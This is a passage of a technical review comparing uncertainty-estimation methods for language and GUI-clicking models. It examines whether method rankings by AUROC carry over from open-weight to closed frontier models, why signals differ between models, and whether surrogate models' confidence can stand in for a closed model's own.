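The open-weight models were the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL and two models built for operating screens, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B. The closed models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All seven were tested on the ScreenSpot-V2, ScreenSpot-Pro, OSWorld-G and UI-Vision datasets.

For each screenshot, a model gave one main click, five more with randomness turned on, three after a rewording of the instruction and three after a change to the image. Kumar and colleagues could compute 27 uncertainty signals on the open-weight models but only eight on the closed ones, because the others need token probabilities or internal states. They dropped those signals rather than approximate them, so the eight use the same formulas on every model.

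Three of the eight methods use the positions of the five random clicks. One counts the separate places clicked, treating clicks within 50 pixels of each other as the same place. Another, semantic entropy, measures how evenly the clicks are spread over those places. The third, CCP, is the share of the five clicks that land within 50 pixels of the main click. A fourth method compares the text of the replies. Two more rely on a stated confidence level, obtained in one step or in two. The last two measure how far the click moves when the instruction is reworded or the image is altered.

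The study calculates each method's AUROC for one model on one dataset, which it calls a cell, and ranks the methods from best to worst. It then compares the rankings from two cells using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. With n methods and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a method's ranks in the two cells.

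The table works this through for OSWorld-G, comparing the larger Qwen model with GPT-5.4.

| Method | AUROC, Qwen 72B | Rank | AUROC, GPT-5.4 | Rank | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.774 | 1 | 0.608 | 6 | 5 |
| CCP | 0.772 | 2 | 0.619 | 5 | 3 |
| Number of places clicked | 0.771 | 3 | 0.608 | 7 | 4 |
| Altered image | 0.677 | 4 | 0.590 | 8 | 4 |
| Reworded instruction | 0.667 | 5 | 0.620 | 4 | 1 |
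| Stated confidence, one step | 0.622 | 6 | 0.703 | 2 | 4 |
| Text similarity | 0.539 | 7 | 0.674 | 3 | 4 |
| Stated confidence, two steps | 0.538 | 8 | 0.770 | 1 | 7 |

The squared rank differences for the eight methods add up to 148, so the Spearman correlation between their rankings on the open-weight model and on GPT-5.4 is 1 − 888/504 = −0.76. The worst method on the open-weight model was the best on GPT-5.4.

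### Rankings carried over between open-weight models but not to closed ones

Across all 120 pairs of the 16 open-weight cells, the average correlation using all 27 methods was 0.705. The highest was 0.969, between POINTS-GUI-G's results on OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro. Pairs that differed only in dataset averaged 0.79, and pairs that differed only in model averaged 0.69.

To test whether method rankings carry over to closed models, Kumar and colleagues compared each closed model's ranking on a dataset with the larger Qwen model's ranking on the same dataset. Across the 12 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.08 (95% interval −0.22 to 0.37), with individual values from −0.76 to 0.88. On average, the open-weight ranking barely predicted the ranking on a closed model.

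The smaller number of methods doesn't explain the drop. When Kumar and colleagues ranked only the eight shared methods on the open-weight models, the average correlation between different models on the same dataset was still 0.62.

Methods based on internal states, such as probes, came first in 13 of the 16 open-weight cells, but nobody outside the three companies can run them on these closed models. The published AUROCs suggest that losing this access lowers performance. Over the open-weight cells, the best of all 27 methods averaged 0.84, while the best of the eight shared methods averaged 0.75. On the closed models, the best of the eight averaged 0.76. Closed models therefore produced signals about as useful as those from open-weight models with the same access, but often through a different method.

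### Are closed models a class apart?

If closed models formed a class of their own, their rankings should at least resemble one another. They hardly do. The average correlation over all 66 pairs of closed cells was 0.127, not much above the 0.08 between open and closed. The published AUROCs allow a more detailed comparison on the shared eight methods:

| Average correlation | Open-weight models | Closed models |
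|---|---|---|
| Same model, two datasets | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Two models, same dataset | 0.62 | 0.08 |

The top row matters most to an operator who has already tested a closed model on one task. That test was a poor guide to the next dataset, though it would have been a good one for an open-weight model. Gemini's rankings on three of the datasets agreed almost perfectly with one another, with correlations of 0.9 or above, but correlated negatively with its ranking on UI-Vision. The closed results were therefore often specific to the combination of model and dataset, not just to the model.

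The average of 0.08 also hides a split between the companies' models. On OSWorld-G, all four open-weight rankings correlated strongly with Claude Sonnet 4.6's (0.81 to 0.90) but negatively with GPT-5.4's (−0.60 to −0.76) and Gemini's (−0.48 to −0.57). Much of this split comes from stated confidence, which ranked near the bottom on the open-weight models and Sonnet but near the top on GPT-5.4 and Gemini. One-step stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Gemini, 0.67 on GPT-5.4 and 0.55 on Sonnet. The Sonnet figure is no better than those for the open-weight models, so being closed isn't enough to make a model's stated confidence informative.

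### How much of this could be noise?

With only eight methods to rank, two unrelated rankings would typically have a correlation 0.3 or 0.4 away from zero, and a correlation would have to pass about ±0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. Four of the 12 correlations between open-weight and closed models passed that threshold, when we would expect fewer than one by chance. Two were positive, both for Sonnet, and two were negative, one each for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. This looks more like real agreement in some cases and real reversal in others than pure noise. But the test treats the methods as independent, and three of them use the same five clicks, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if all eight were independent.

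Small changes in the scores could reorder some rankings. On ScreenSpot-Pro, for example, all eight methods had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.74 on GPT-5.4. The interval around 0.08 is probably too narrow, because Kumar and colleagues calculated it by resampling the 12 pairs as if they were independent, but those pairs involve only one open-weight model and three closed ones.

That one open-weight model may also be unrepresentative. Kumar and colleagues ran the larger Qwen model with its weights compressed to four bits each. On ScreenSpot-Pro, signals based on its random clicks were at chance (an AUROC of 0.505 for semantic entropy), while the 7-billion-parameter version reached 0.80. Repeating the comparison with the published AUROCs for the other three open-weight models gives averages of 0.09 for the smaller Qwen model, 0.18 for UI-TARS and 0.11 for POINTS-GUI-G, so the weak transfer isn't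 specific to the compressed model.

### The cost of copying the open-weight winner

Rank correlation treats a gap of 0.01 in AUROC like a gap of 0.3, so it is a poor measure of how much worse a bad choice performs. Someone with only the open-weight results would probably have picked CCP, which came first among the eight shared methods in 11 of the 16 open-weight cells. On the closed models, CCP was still the best choice in six of 12 cells, and stated confidence was best in the other six.

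CCP, the best method on open-weight models, averages an AUROC of 0.68 when used everywhere on the closed models, compared with 0.76 for the best method for each model and dataset. The 0.76 is slightly optimistic because nobody would know the best method in advance. The loss from using CCP varied widely. On UI-Vision, GPT-5.4's best method beat it by less than 0.01, and CCP would have been a tolerable default for Sonnet on three datasets. It would have been a serious mistake for Gemini on three datasets, including ScreenSpot-V2, where CCP scored only 0.596 and one-step stated confidence scored 0.966.

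### Accuracy did not decide how good the signals were

On this task, the frontier models were often less accurate than the open-weight ones. Sonnet got 45.2% of ScreenSpot-V2 right, while the larger Qwen model got 92.7%. Kumar and colleagues gave each model a single attempt without tools to keep the comparison fair. Under those conditions GPT-5.4 got 36.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but they note that it reaches 85.4% when it can crop and enlarge the image repeatedly. The study therefore tests how methods carry over from open-weight to closed models, but not how they perform as models become more competent at the task. The methods might also rank differently if the closed models used their usual tools.

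Because the results cover a range of accuracies, they can also help show whether uncertainty signals fail wherever a model gets most answers wrong. The table covers nine of the 28 cells and shows the highest AUROC that any available method reached in each.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-Vision | 15.2% | 0.816 |
| UI-TARS | UI-Vision | 21.4% | 0.825 |
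| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 27.4% | 0.883 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OSWorld-G | 31.1% | 0.880 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ScreenSpot-V2 | 44.7% | 0.966 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ScreenSpot-V2 | 45.2% | 0.648 |
| GPT-5.4 | ScreenSpot-V2 | 87.0% | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | ScreenSpot-V2 | 92.7% | 0.764 |
| POINTS-GUI-G | ScreenSpot-V2 | 95.5% | 0.843 |

The rank correlation between accuracy and best AUROC is about −0.1 in both the 16 open-weight cells and the 12 closed cells. The guessing model predicts this, since a random click rarely hits a small target. Low accuracy still limits how useful the signal can be. If at most 10% of its clicks could be wrong, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could act on only 17% of UI-Vision items, even with a perfect signal.

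Sonnet and Gemini were almost equally accurate on ScreenSpot-V2, but Sonnet's best AUROC was 0.65 and Gemini's was 0.97. Gemini's figure is somewhat suspect. Its stated confidence fell into two groups. It gave near-certain confidence to 125 clicks, 95% of which were right, and the lowest possible confidence to 148 clicks, 98% of which were wrong. Those two groups alone give an AUROC of about 0.97.

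Kumar and colleagues checked this pattern and consider the signal genuine under their single-attempt rules. But they also report that Gemini left out its one-step confidence on about half of its calls and mixed two coordinate systems in about a tenth of its clicks. They recorded missing confidences as missing, and 273 of 300 items on this dataset have a score, so the omissions can't all have become zeros. It would still help to know what Gemini wrote on those 148 items. If it couldn't produce a sensible click on many of them, a simple check of the output might have caught those too.

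### Where other studies agree

The other studies that include both kinds of model test this less directly, but one published enough detail for the same calculation. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* tested 11 methods based on repeated answers on three open-weight models and GPT-5-mini, a small closed model, using 500 questions from each of three text datasets. Within each dataset, the average correlation between method rankings is 0.47 for two open-weight models and 0.21 for an open-weight model and GPT-5-mini. This drop is in the same direction as in the clicking results, but it is smaller and based on only one closed model.

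Choosing the best method on the open-weight models and using it on GPT-5-mini would have lost little performance. Deg, which measures how strongly the sampled answers support one another, had the highest average on the open-weight models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* also reports Deg as one of the two best methods overall. On GPT-5-mini, Deg fell to sixth of 11, but it scored only about 0.02 below the best method, which rewords the question and checks whether the answer stays the same.

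A larger change appears when Deg is set against confidence stated in a single run. The table averages AUROC over the three datasets.

| Model | Stated confidence | Deg |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Agreement between answers was clearly better on all three open-weight models, and stated confidence was slightly better on the closed one. The same shift appeared on GPT-5.4 and Gemini in the clicking task, which used different questions and different versions of both methods. Finding it in two studies makes it more credible that tests on open-weight models underestimate stated confidence, at least for some companies' models.

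The shift isn't universal, however. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) compared five methods on questions about tables, using Llama, DeepSeek, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the broad order carried over from the open-weight models to the closed ones. Methods that use sampling or vary the question had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86 on all four models, while stated confidence and P(True) ranged from 0.42 to 0.76. Gemini was again a partial exception. The interval for its stated confidence overlapped with those of the sampling methods, but its P(True) was worse than chance, at 0.42, so a general finding about "self-assessment" based on either method would have been misleading.

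*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 uncertainty methods on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Classifiers trained on labelled answers led on four of Llama's five usable datasets. On GPT-5.4, methods that need no such training led or shared the lead on six of seven. Part of that difference may arise because GPT-5.4's interface returned the probability of only one candidate per token, which gave the classifiers less information. The datasets were also small, with 30 to 200 questions each, and on every one the leading method's interval overlapped with at least one other method's. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the best method for each of the four models was a version of CoCoA, which multiplies the model's uncertainty about its answer by how much that answer differs from other samples.

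The best method can change with the dataset even on a single closed model, as it did for each closed model in the clicking task. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), P(True) beat semantic entropy on GPT-4.1 by 0.895 to 0.625 on science questions, but lost by 0.632 to 0.754 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Results were more consistent across older closed models. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025), the best method differed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, but on average sampling agreement was within about one percentage point of the best method for each model.

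General patterns seem to carry over to frontier models better than rankings of methods do. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 methods on four open-weight models and GPT-4.1. When questions combined several sources of uncertainty, such as gaps in knowledge and more than one valid answer, every method got worse on every model. When fewer sources were combined, all 16 methods still got worse on GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 12B, but a few improved slightly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the results did not split between open and closed models.

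### Combining signals instead of choosing one

If the best single method is hard to predict, an operator might do better by combining several. Pawar and colleagues tested a classifier that used both token probabilities and disagreement between answers, and it came within 0.05 AUROC of the best method in 20 of 26 combinations of model and dataset. That makes it a safer default than any single signal, but they trained it separately on labelled answers from each model, so only the method of building it carried over between models.

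In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) also tested whether a fitted combination of signals carries over. They asked each of 12 models a question directly, then in two steps, and checked whether the two answers agreed. They combined this check with sampling agreement, fitted the weights on 11 models and applied them to the twelfth. The combination raised AUROC by an average of 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the dataset, compared with sampling agreement from three runs alone. The 12 models included closed ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but most had open weights, and the averages don't show how much the closed ones gained.

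Simple averaging is less dependable. Kumar and colleagues put pairs of signals on a common scale and averaged them. On the closed models, the average beat the best single method in only 10 of 36 attempts. This is a demanding comparison because the best method was picked after the results were known, but it means an operator can't rely on averaging two signals to make up for not knowing which one works.

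## Why does a signal behave differently from one model to the next?

Knowing why a signal works on one model and fails on another could help an operator choose which methods to test. Studies suggest several causes, including what a model's interface returns, how developers train the model and how users ask for its confidence. Few studies separate these causes, and the cleanest comparisons mostly use open-weight models.

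### What the interface leaves out

Sometimes users can't compute a signal, or can compute it only from part of the data it needs. The newest closed models, for example, return token probabilities rarely or not at all. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, with their probabilities, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Gemini 2.5 Pro also returned up to 20, but Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro return none.

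An interface that returns fewer candidate tokens can weaken a signal without removing it. G-Eval, a method for grading texts with a language model, asks for a rating and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model gives one text a 55% chance of a 4, 35% of a 5 and 10% of a 3. It gives a second text 55% of a 4, 10% of a 5 and 35% of a 3. The averages are 4.25 and 3.75. If the interface returned only the chosen token and its probability, both texts would get the same result, a 4 at 55%.

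How much users lose without access to a model's internal states varies. In the clicking benchmark, excluding methods that can't be used on closed models lowered the best AUROC on open-weight models by about 0.09 on average. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap on reasoning tasks. Its method, which reads signs of doubt from a model's internal state, had an average AUROC of 0.71 from a single run, compared with 0.68 for semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of ten sampled answers. On tasks like these, losing the internal states may increase the computation needed for a good signal more than it reduces the signal's quality.

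Access can't explain why the same text-only method gives different results on two models, so the other causes have to account for that.

### Training after pretraining

Training a model to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly can change its token probabilities, because it makes preferred answers more likely even if the model learns nothing new about the subject. It can also change how often the model says it is "95%" confident rather than "60%". Two models with similar knowledge can therefore have different signals, as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base and instruct models did.

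*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* reports a result that may be due to such training. The table shows AUROC on two sets of questions, one about Wikipedia tables and a harder one called TableBench. For the last column, the model answered each question four times, with the question's table in a different file format each time, and the signal was the share of answers that agreed.

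| Questions | Model | Stated confidence | P(True) | Agreement across formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia tables | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.812 | 0.507 | 0.776 |
| Wikipedia tables | GPT-4o-mini | 0.664 | 0.608 | 0.735 |
| Wikipedia tables | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.568 | 0.737 |
| TableBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.756 | 0.423 | 0.794 |
| TableBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.747 | 0.699 | 0.776 |
| TableBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.697 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
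| TableBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.852 |
| TableBench | GPT-4o | 0.723 | 0.768 | not run |

Stated confidence also beat P(True) in four of the six rows for other models, so Gemini is unusual for the size of the gap. Gemini was also the only model whose stated confidence beat agreement across formats, though only on the Wikipedia tables.

The study suggests that Gemini's stated confidence is distributed differently because of its training on human feedback. On the Wikipedia tables, Gemini's confidence averaged 89%, while the other four models averaged between 95.5% and 99.5%, which left little room to separate right answers from wrong ones. This explanation is conjecture, because nobody outside Google can test Gemini before and after that training. Gemini's errors may also have been easier to flag. The study classifies 174 of them as format mismatches and 30 as refusals, more than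 for any other model it lists, and low confidence on those alone would raise AUROC.

The poor P(True) result may be an artifact of how the scores were collected. On the Wikipedia tables, Gemini's P(True) averaged 0.51 and its accuracy was 74.5%. The difference is 0.23, almost the same as the calibration error of 0.24. A score that stayed near 0.5 for nearly every answer would produce these figures. This could happen, for example, if a program fills in a default score when it can't read the model's reply. The low AUROC is therefore weak evidence that Gemini judges its own answers badly.

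The two signals were also applied to different answers on the Wikipedia tables, since Gemini got 65.5% right in the stated-confidence runs and 74.5% in the P(True) runs. That difference can't fully explain the gap, which was just as wide on TableBench, where accuracy was 37% for both.

### Model generation

A prompt that suits one generation of models may not suit the next. Hsiao had ten closed models judge whether 2,700 summaries, claims and other texts were faithful to their sources, and state their confidence from 0 to 100. In a longer version of the prompt, Hsiao also warned the models that they had been overconfident in the past and told them to argue for "true" and then for "false" before deciding. Both versions asked for confidence, so the comparison measures only the effect of these additions.

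The table shows how the longer prompt changed balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. It also shows calibration error under each prompt.

| Model | Change in balanced accuracy (points) | Calibration error, short prompt | Calibration error, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.1 | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| o1 | −1.4 | 11.0% | 5.8% |
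| GPT-4.1 | −2.4 | 11.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.2 | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.7 | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.6 | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.6 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.1 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.2 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.3 | 13.1% | 11.2% |

Calibration improved for all ten models, but the five older models lost an average of 1.8 points of accuracy, while the five newer ones gained 0.7. Hsiao labels the groups "pre-2025" and "post-2025", but the older group includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in April and June 2025, so the dividing line is closer to mid-2025.

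The warning produced nearly all the improvement in calibration. On its own, it cut calibration error by 4.5 points in older models and 3.6 in newer ones, while the debate alone barely changed the error. A warning about past overconfidence gives the model no evidence about the text it is judging, so the warning may lower the confidence scores without making them rank the answers any better. The study didn't measure AUROC, which would show whether the ranking improved.

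A second experiment, by Hsiao, came closer to testing the ranking by comparing models' scores for news summaries with experts' ratings of qualities such as coherence and relevance. Stated confidence agreed more closely with the experts in each successive model, from GPT-4o through GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, while the agreement of G-Eval scores, which use token probabilities, rose and fell. This goes against the older advice to prefer token probabilities. But the experiment covers only four models from one company, and judging a summary's quality is a different task from spotting a factual error.

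Newer models also differ from older ones in training, general capability and how they reason, all at once. A model's release date may help predict how it will respond to a prompt, but it doesn't show which of these differences causes the response.

### Reasoning before the answer

Long reasoning within each run may change how informative repeated runs are. Del and colleagues measured how signals from their three open-weight reasoning models changed as they increased the number of runs per question, up to eight. To get one stated confidence from several runs, they averaged the confidence stated in the runs that gave the most common answer. Their combined signal is the average of this figure and the agreement between runs.

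| Subjects | Signal | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | Agreement | – | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | Combined | – | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Science and engineering | Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Science and engineering | Agreement | – | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Science and engineering | Combined | – | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
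| Humanities and other | Stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Humanities and other | Agreement | – | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Humanities and other | Combined | – | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Agreement starts low partly because two runs can only agree or disagree. If they agree on 90% of the questions a model gets right and on 50% of those it gets wrong, AUROC is ½(1 + 0.9 − 0.5) = 0.70. Even with eight runs, agreement performed worse on average than stated confidence in all three groups, and combining the two signals after two runs worked better than using either one alone after eight.

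The models behind these averages differ widely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, going from two runs to eight raised the AUROC of agreement from 0.66 to 0.76 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.67 to 0.77 for the DeepSeek model, but only from 0.57 to 0.60 for Qwen3-30B. Qwen3 probably repeated many of its wrong answers across runs, and agreement can't reveal those errors. The AUROC of its stated confidence still rose from 0.67 with one run to 0.78 with eight.

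The most direct test of how reasoning affects these signals compared gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort, which kept the model's parameters the same. With the same total number of tokens, agreement between runs was a much weaker signal at high effort on mathematics, physics and psychology questions, while stated confidence remained a strong one. Some of this weakness may come from the fixed token budget, since longer reasoning leaves room for fewer runs.

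Long reasoning also makes the length of a response informative, because wrong answers tend to be longer. Braun and colleagues tested three open-weight reasoning models on four benchmarks and found that token count alone had an average AUROC of 0.69, about as good as several established methods. When they compared only responses of similar length, the AUROC of token count fell to 0.52. TokUR, which makes small changes to a model's parameters to estimate its uncertainty about each token, fell from 0.70 to 0.60, while semantic entropy fell only from 0.68 to 0.66. A signal that depends heavily on length would be less useful on a model whose wrong answers aren't longer than its right ones.

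### How the prompt asks for confidence

Models use the same confidence scale differently, even when they are given the same request for a rating from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang found that each model's three most common ratings covered between 78% and 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common rating was 100, which it gave to 68% of its answers, and GPT-5.2's was 95, which it gave to 42%. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100, and GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of those it rated 95. A rule that accepts only answers rated 100 would therefore keep most of Gemini's answers and reject all those GPT-5.2 rated 95, although the rejected answers were right more often.

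Dai and Wang then changed the endpoints of the scale. The table shows their version of the M-ratio, which can be used to compare different ways of asking the same model.

| Model | Scale 0–20 | Scale 0–100 | Scale 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
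| Qwen3-30B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The 0–20 scale did slightly better than the usual one on every model, and the 60–100 scale did much worse. Models kept their replies close to the top of the narrower range instead of spreading them across it. They also kept a strong preference for round numbers. On a scale from 3 to 38, which has few round numbers, between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside the range.

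Part of the drop on the 60–100 scale may come from the measure, which counts confidence as high above a fixed fraction of the scale, such as nine-tenths. That point is 90 on a 0–100 scale but 96 on a 60–100 scale. A model that kept replying "95" would therefore move from high confidence to low without changing its behaviour. AUROC has no fixed threshold, so it would suit this comparison better.

The choice between the two sensible scales explains little of the difference between these models. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the M-ratio by 0.03 to 0.07, while the models differed by up to 0.30 on the same scale. The models ranked in the same order on both scales.

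The wording of the request has effects of a similar size. Del and colleagues compared six ways of asking a model for its confidence, including a plain request, a request to check the reasoning first, and a second pass in which the model rates the finished reasoning. Average AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.74 in mathematics and from 0.68 to 0.72 in humanities. The plain request was the best in science, at 0.77, but the second-worst in humanities, at 0.70. The prompt can therefore slightly change a comparison between two models, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Gemini and the other models on Wikipedia tables.

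### Probes and other readings of internal states

Probes also depend on their training questions. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 kinds of internal feature on open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They used seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. They trained a linear probe for each feature, and 128 to 256 marked answers were usually enough for a useful result.

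The table shows AUROC for Qwen3-8B when the probe was tested on a dataset it was not trained on. "Attention to the question" measures how much the model attends to the question compared with the answer it has written so far. "Internal Variance" combines the entropy of the model's token probabilities with two measures of how much its layers differ.

| Feature | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
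|---|---|---|
| Attention to the question | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Average internal state | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Internal state at the last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal Variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Attention was the best feature when the format stayed the same but was close to useless when it changed, while Internal Variance worked almost as well after the change. Srey and colleagues suggest that detailed features also carry information about the type of task, which a probe can learn along with the signs of an error. More complex probes generally transferred worse, which fits this explanation.

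Which features transfer best also depends on the model. On Gemma 3 12B, the detailed features again lost much of their advantage when the format changed, but the features ranked quite differently and none was consistently best. Some features even changed direction. When a probe used only a single number for how much the layers differ, training it on two different datasets sometimes led it to rank the same answers in nearly opposite orders. The probe has to learn whether a high number goes with right or wrong answers, and its training data didn't always make that clear.

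The prompt also affects how well probes work. When Srey and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma for one sentence of reasoning before the answer, probes generally became worse at detecting errors, even though the models' accuracy did not fall. Longer reasoning recovered some of the lost performance.

Braun and colleagues measure doubt without training on marked answers. They take words that express doubt or certainty, find the directions in a model's internal state that make each word more likely, and subtract the certainty directions from the doubt directions. Their signal, U-Lens, measures doubt this way at the end of the reasoning and multiplies the result by the average entropy of the token probabilities. Pushing the internal state along the same directions made models hesitate even on simple questions, which suggests that the directions affect behaviour and don't just correlate with it.

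The table compares U-Lens with four other methods by their AUROC among responses of similar length. Feature-Gaps uses the model's internal states but requires labelled data, and Self-Certainty measures how far token probabilities are from uniform.

| Method | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Lens | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |
| Feature-Gaps | 0.662 | 0.635 | 0.602 |
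| Semantic entropy | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| TokUR | 0.651 | 0.613 | 0.542 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.561 | 0.691 | 0.624 |

U-Lens ranked first on all three models, but the order of the other methods changed. Of the 13 methods in the full comparison, Self-Certainty tied for second on Qwen3.5 but ranked tenth on Gemma 4. The rank correlation between published AUROCs was 0.91 for Qwen3.5 and Magistral, but only about 0.7 for Gemma 4 and either of them. The two parts of U-Lens also varied in strength. The doubt measurement alone beat entropy on Magistral (0.68 to 0.63) but lost to it on Qwen3.5 (0.67 to 0.69).

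### Which causes are peculiar to closed models?

Two open-weight models can differ in their training, their generation, how they reason, how they respond to a confidence scale and which internal features transfer. The results for Self-Certainty show that a signal can behave very differently between models for these reasons, even when researchers have full access. Among the causes in this section, only the limits of the interface are specific to closed models.

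Those limits also make the other causes harder to study. Researchers can compare an open-weight model before and after instruction training, or check whether a strange P(True) score matches anything in its internal states. Only the developer can do this with a closed model. Outsiders can vary the prompt, the number of runs and sometimes the reasoning effort, so they can measure how a signal changes but often can't tell why.

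In the clicking benchmark, the ranking of methods on a closed model changed a lot from one dataset to the next. None of the causes above easily explains that change, because each model kept the same training and interface throughout. The cause may be an interaction between the model and the type of task. Testing this would require varying the task while keeping the model and the rest of the prompt fixed.

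## Can another model's confidence stand in for the frontier model's own?

An operator who can't get token probabilities from a closed model can use those from an open-weight model instead. Researchers call this second model a surrogate. If the same questions are hard for both models, the closed model should make more errors on questions where the surrogate's confidence is low.

### Llama 2's confidence in GPT-4's answers

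Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, tested the idea on leading closed models of the time. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from 12 datasets and stated its confidence. The researchers also asked Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, the same questions and used the probability it gave to its own choice as the confidence in the closed model's answer. Llama never saw the closed model's answer, so its probability measured only how hard the question was for Llama.

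The table shows AUROC averaged over the datasets. The mixture is a weighted average of the two signals.

| Model that answers | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Llama 2 70B's probability | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.1% | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude v1.3 | 65.5% | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

Llama's probability was far better than GPT-3.5's stated confidence but only 0.01 better than GPT-4's. The paper's headline "AUC" for GPT-4, which rises from 80.5% to 82.1%, is a different measure, selective accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. Random confidence would score 73.5% on it.

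Mixing the signals helped GPT-4 more, mostly by breaking ties. GPT-4 used only eight different confidence values across the 12 datasets and gave 0.9 to half of its answers. A weight of just 0.001 on Llama's probability reorders answers with the same stated confidence but hardly any others. Even that weight raised AUROC to 0.692, achieving 87% of the gain from the best weight. Newer models that state at least 90% confidence on almost everything produce similar ties, so they might benefit in the same way.

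Shrivastava and colleagues found that a surrogate tended to work better when it got the same questions right as the main model. The correlation between which questions the models answered correctly was 0.39 for GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, but 0.19 for GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B. Even so, mixing in the 13B model's probabilities gave 66% of the gain in average selective accuracy that the 70B model's gave. The surrogate did badly on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where Llama's probability had an AUROC of about 0.54, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4's stated confidence.

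### Questions that only one model gets right

The table divides 100 invented questions by which model answers them correctly, to show what a surrogate of this kind can and can't detect.

| | Stronger model right | Stronger model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate right | 55 | 5 |
| Surrogate wrong | 25 | 15 |

Suppose the surrogate's confidence is high on exactly the 60 questions it gets right. The AUROC of that confidence on the stronger model's answers is then ½(1 + 55/80 − 5/20) = 0.72, by the formula for a two-level signal. Accepting the stronger model's answers only on those 60 questions raises accuracy from 80% to 92% (55 of 60), at 60% coverage.

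The surrogate catches the 15 errors that the models share. But it also rejects 25 right answers to questions that were too hard for it but not for the stronger model, and it accepts five wrong answers to questions that were easy for it. Making the surrogate better at judging its own answers would fix neither problem, since its confidence here already matches its own results perfectly.

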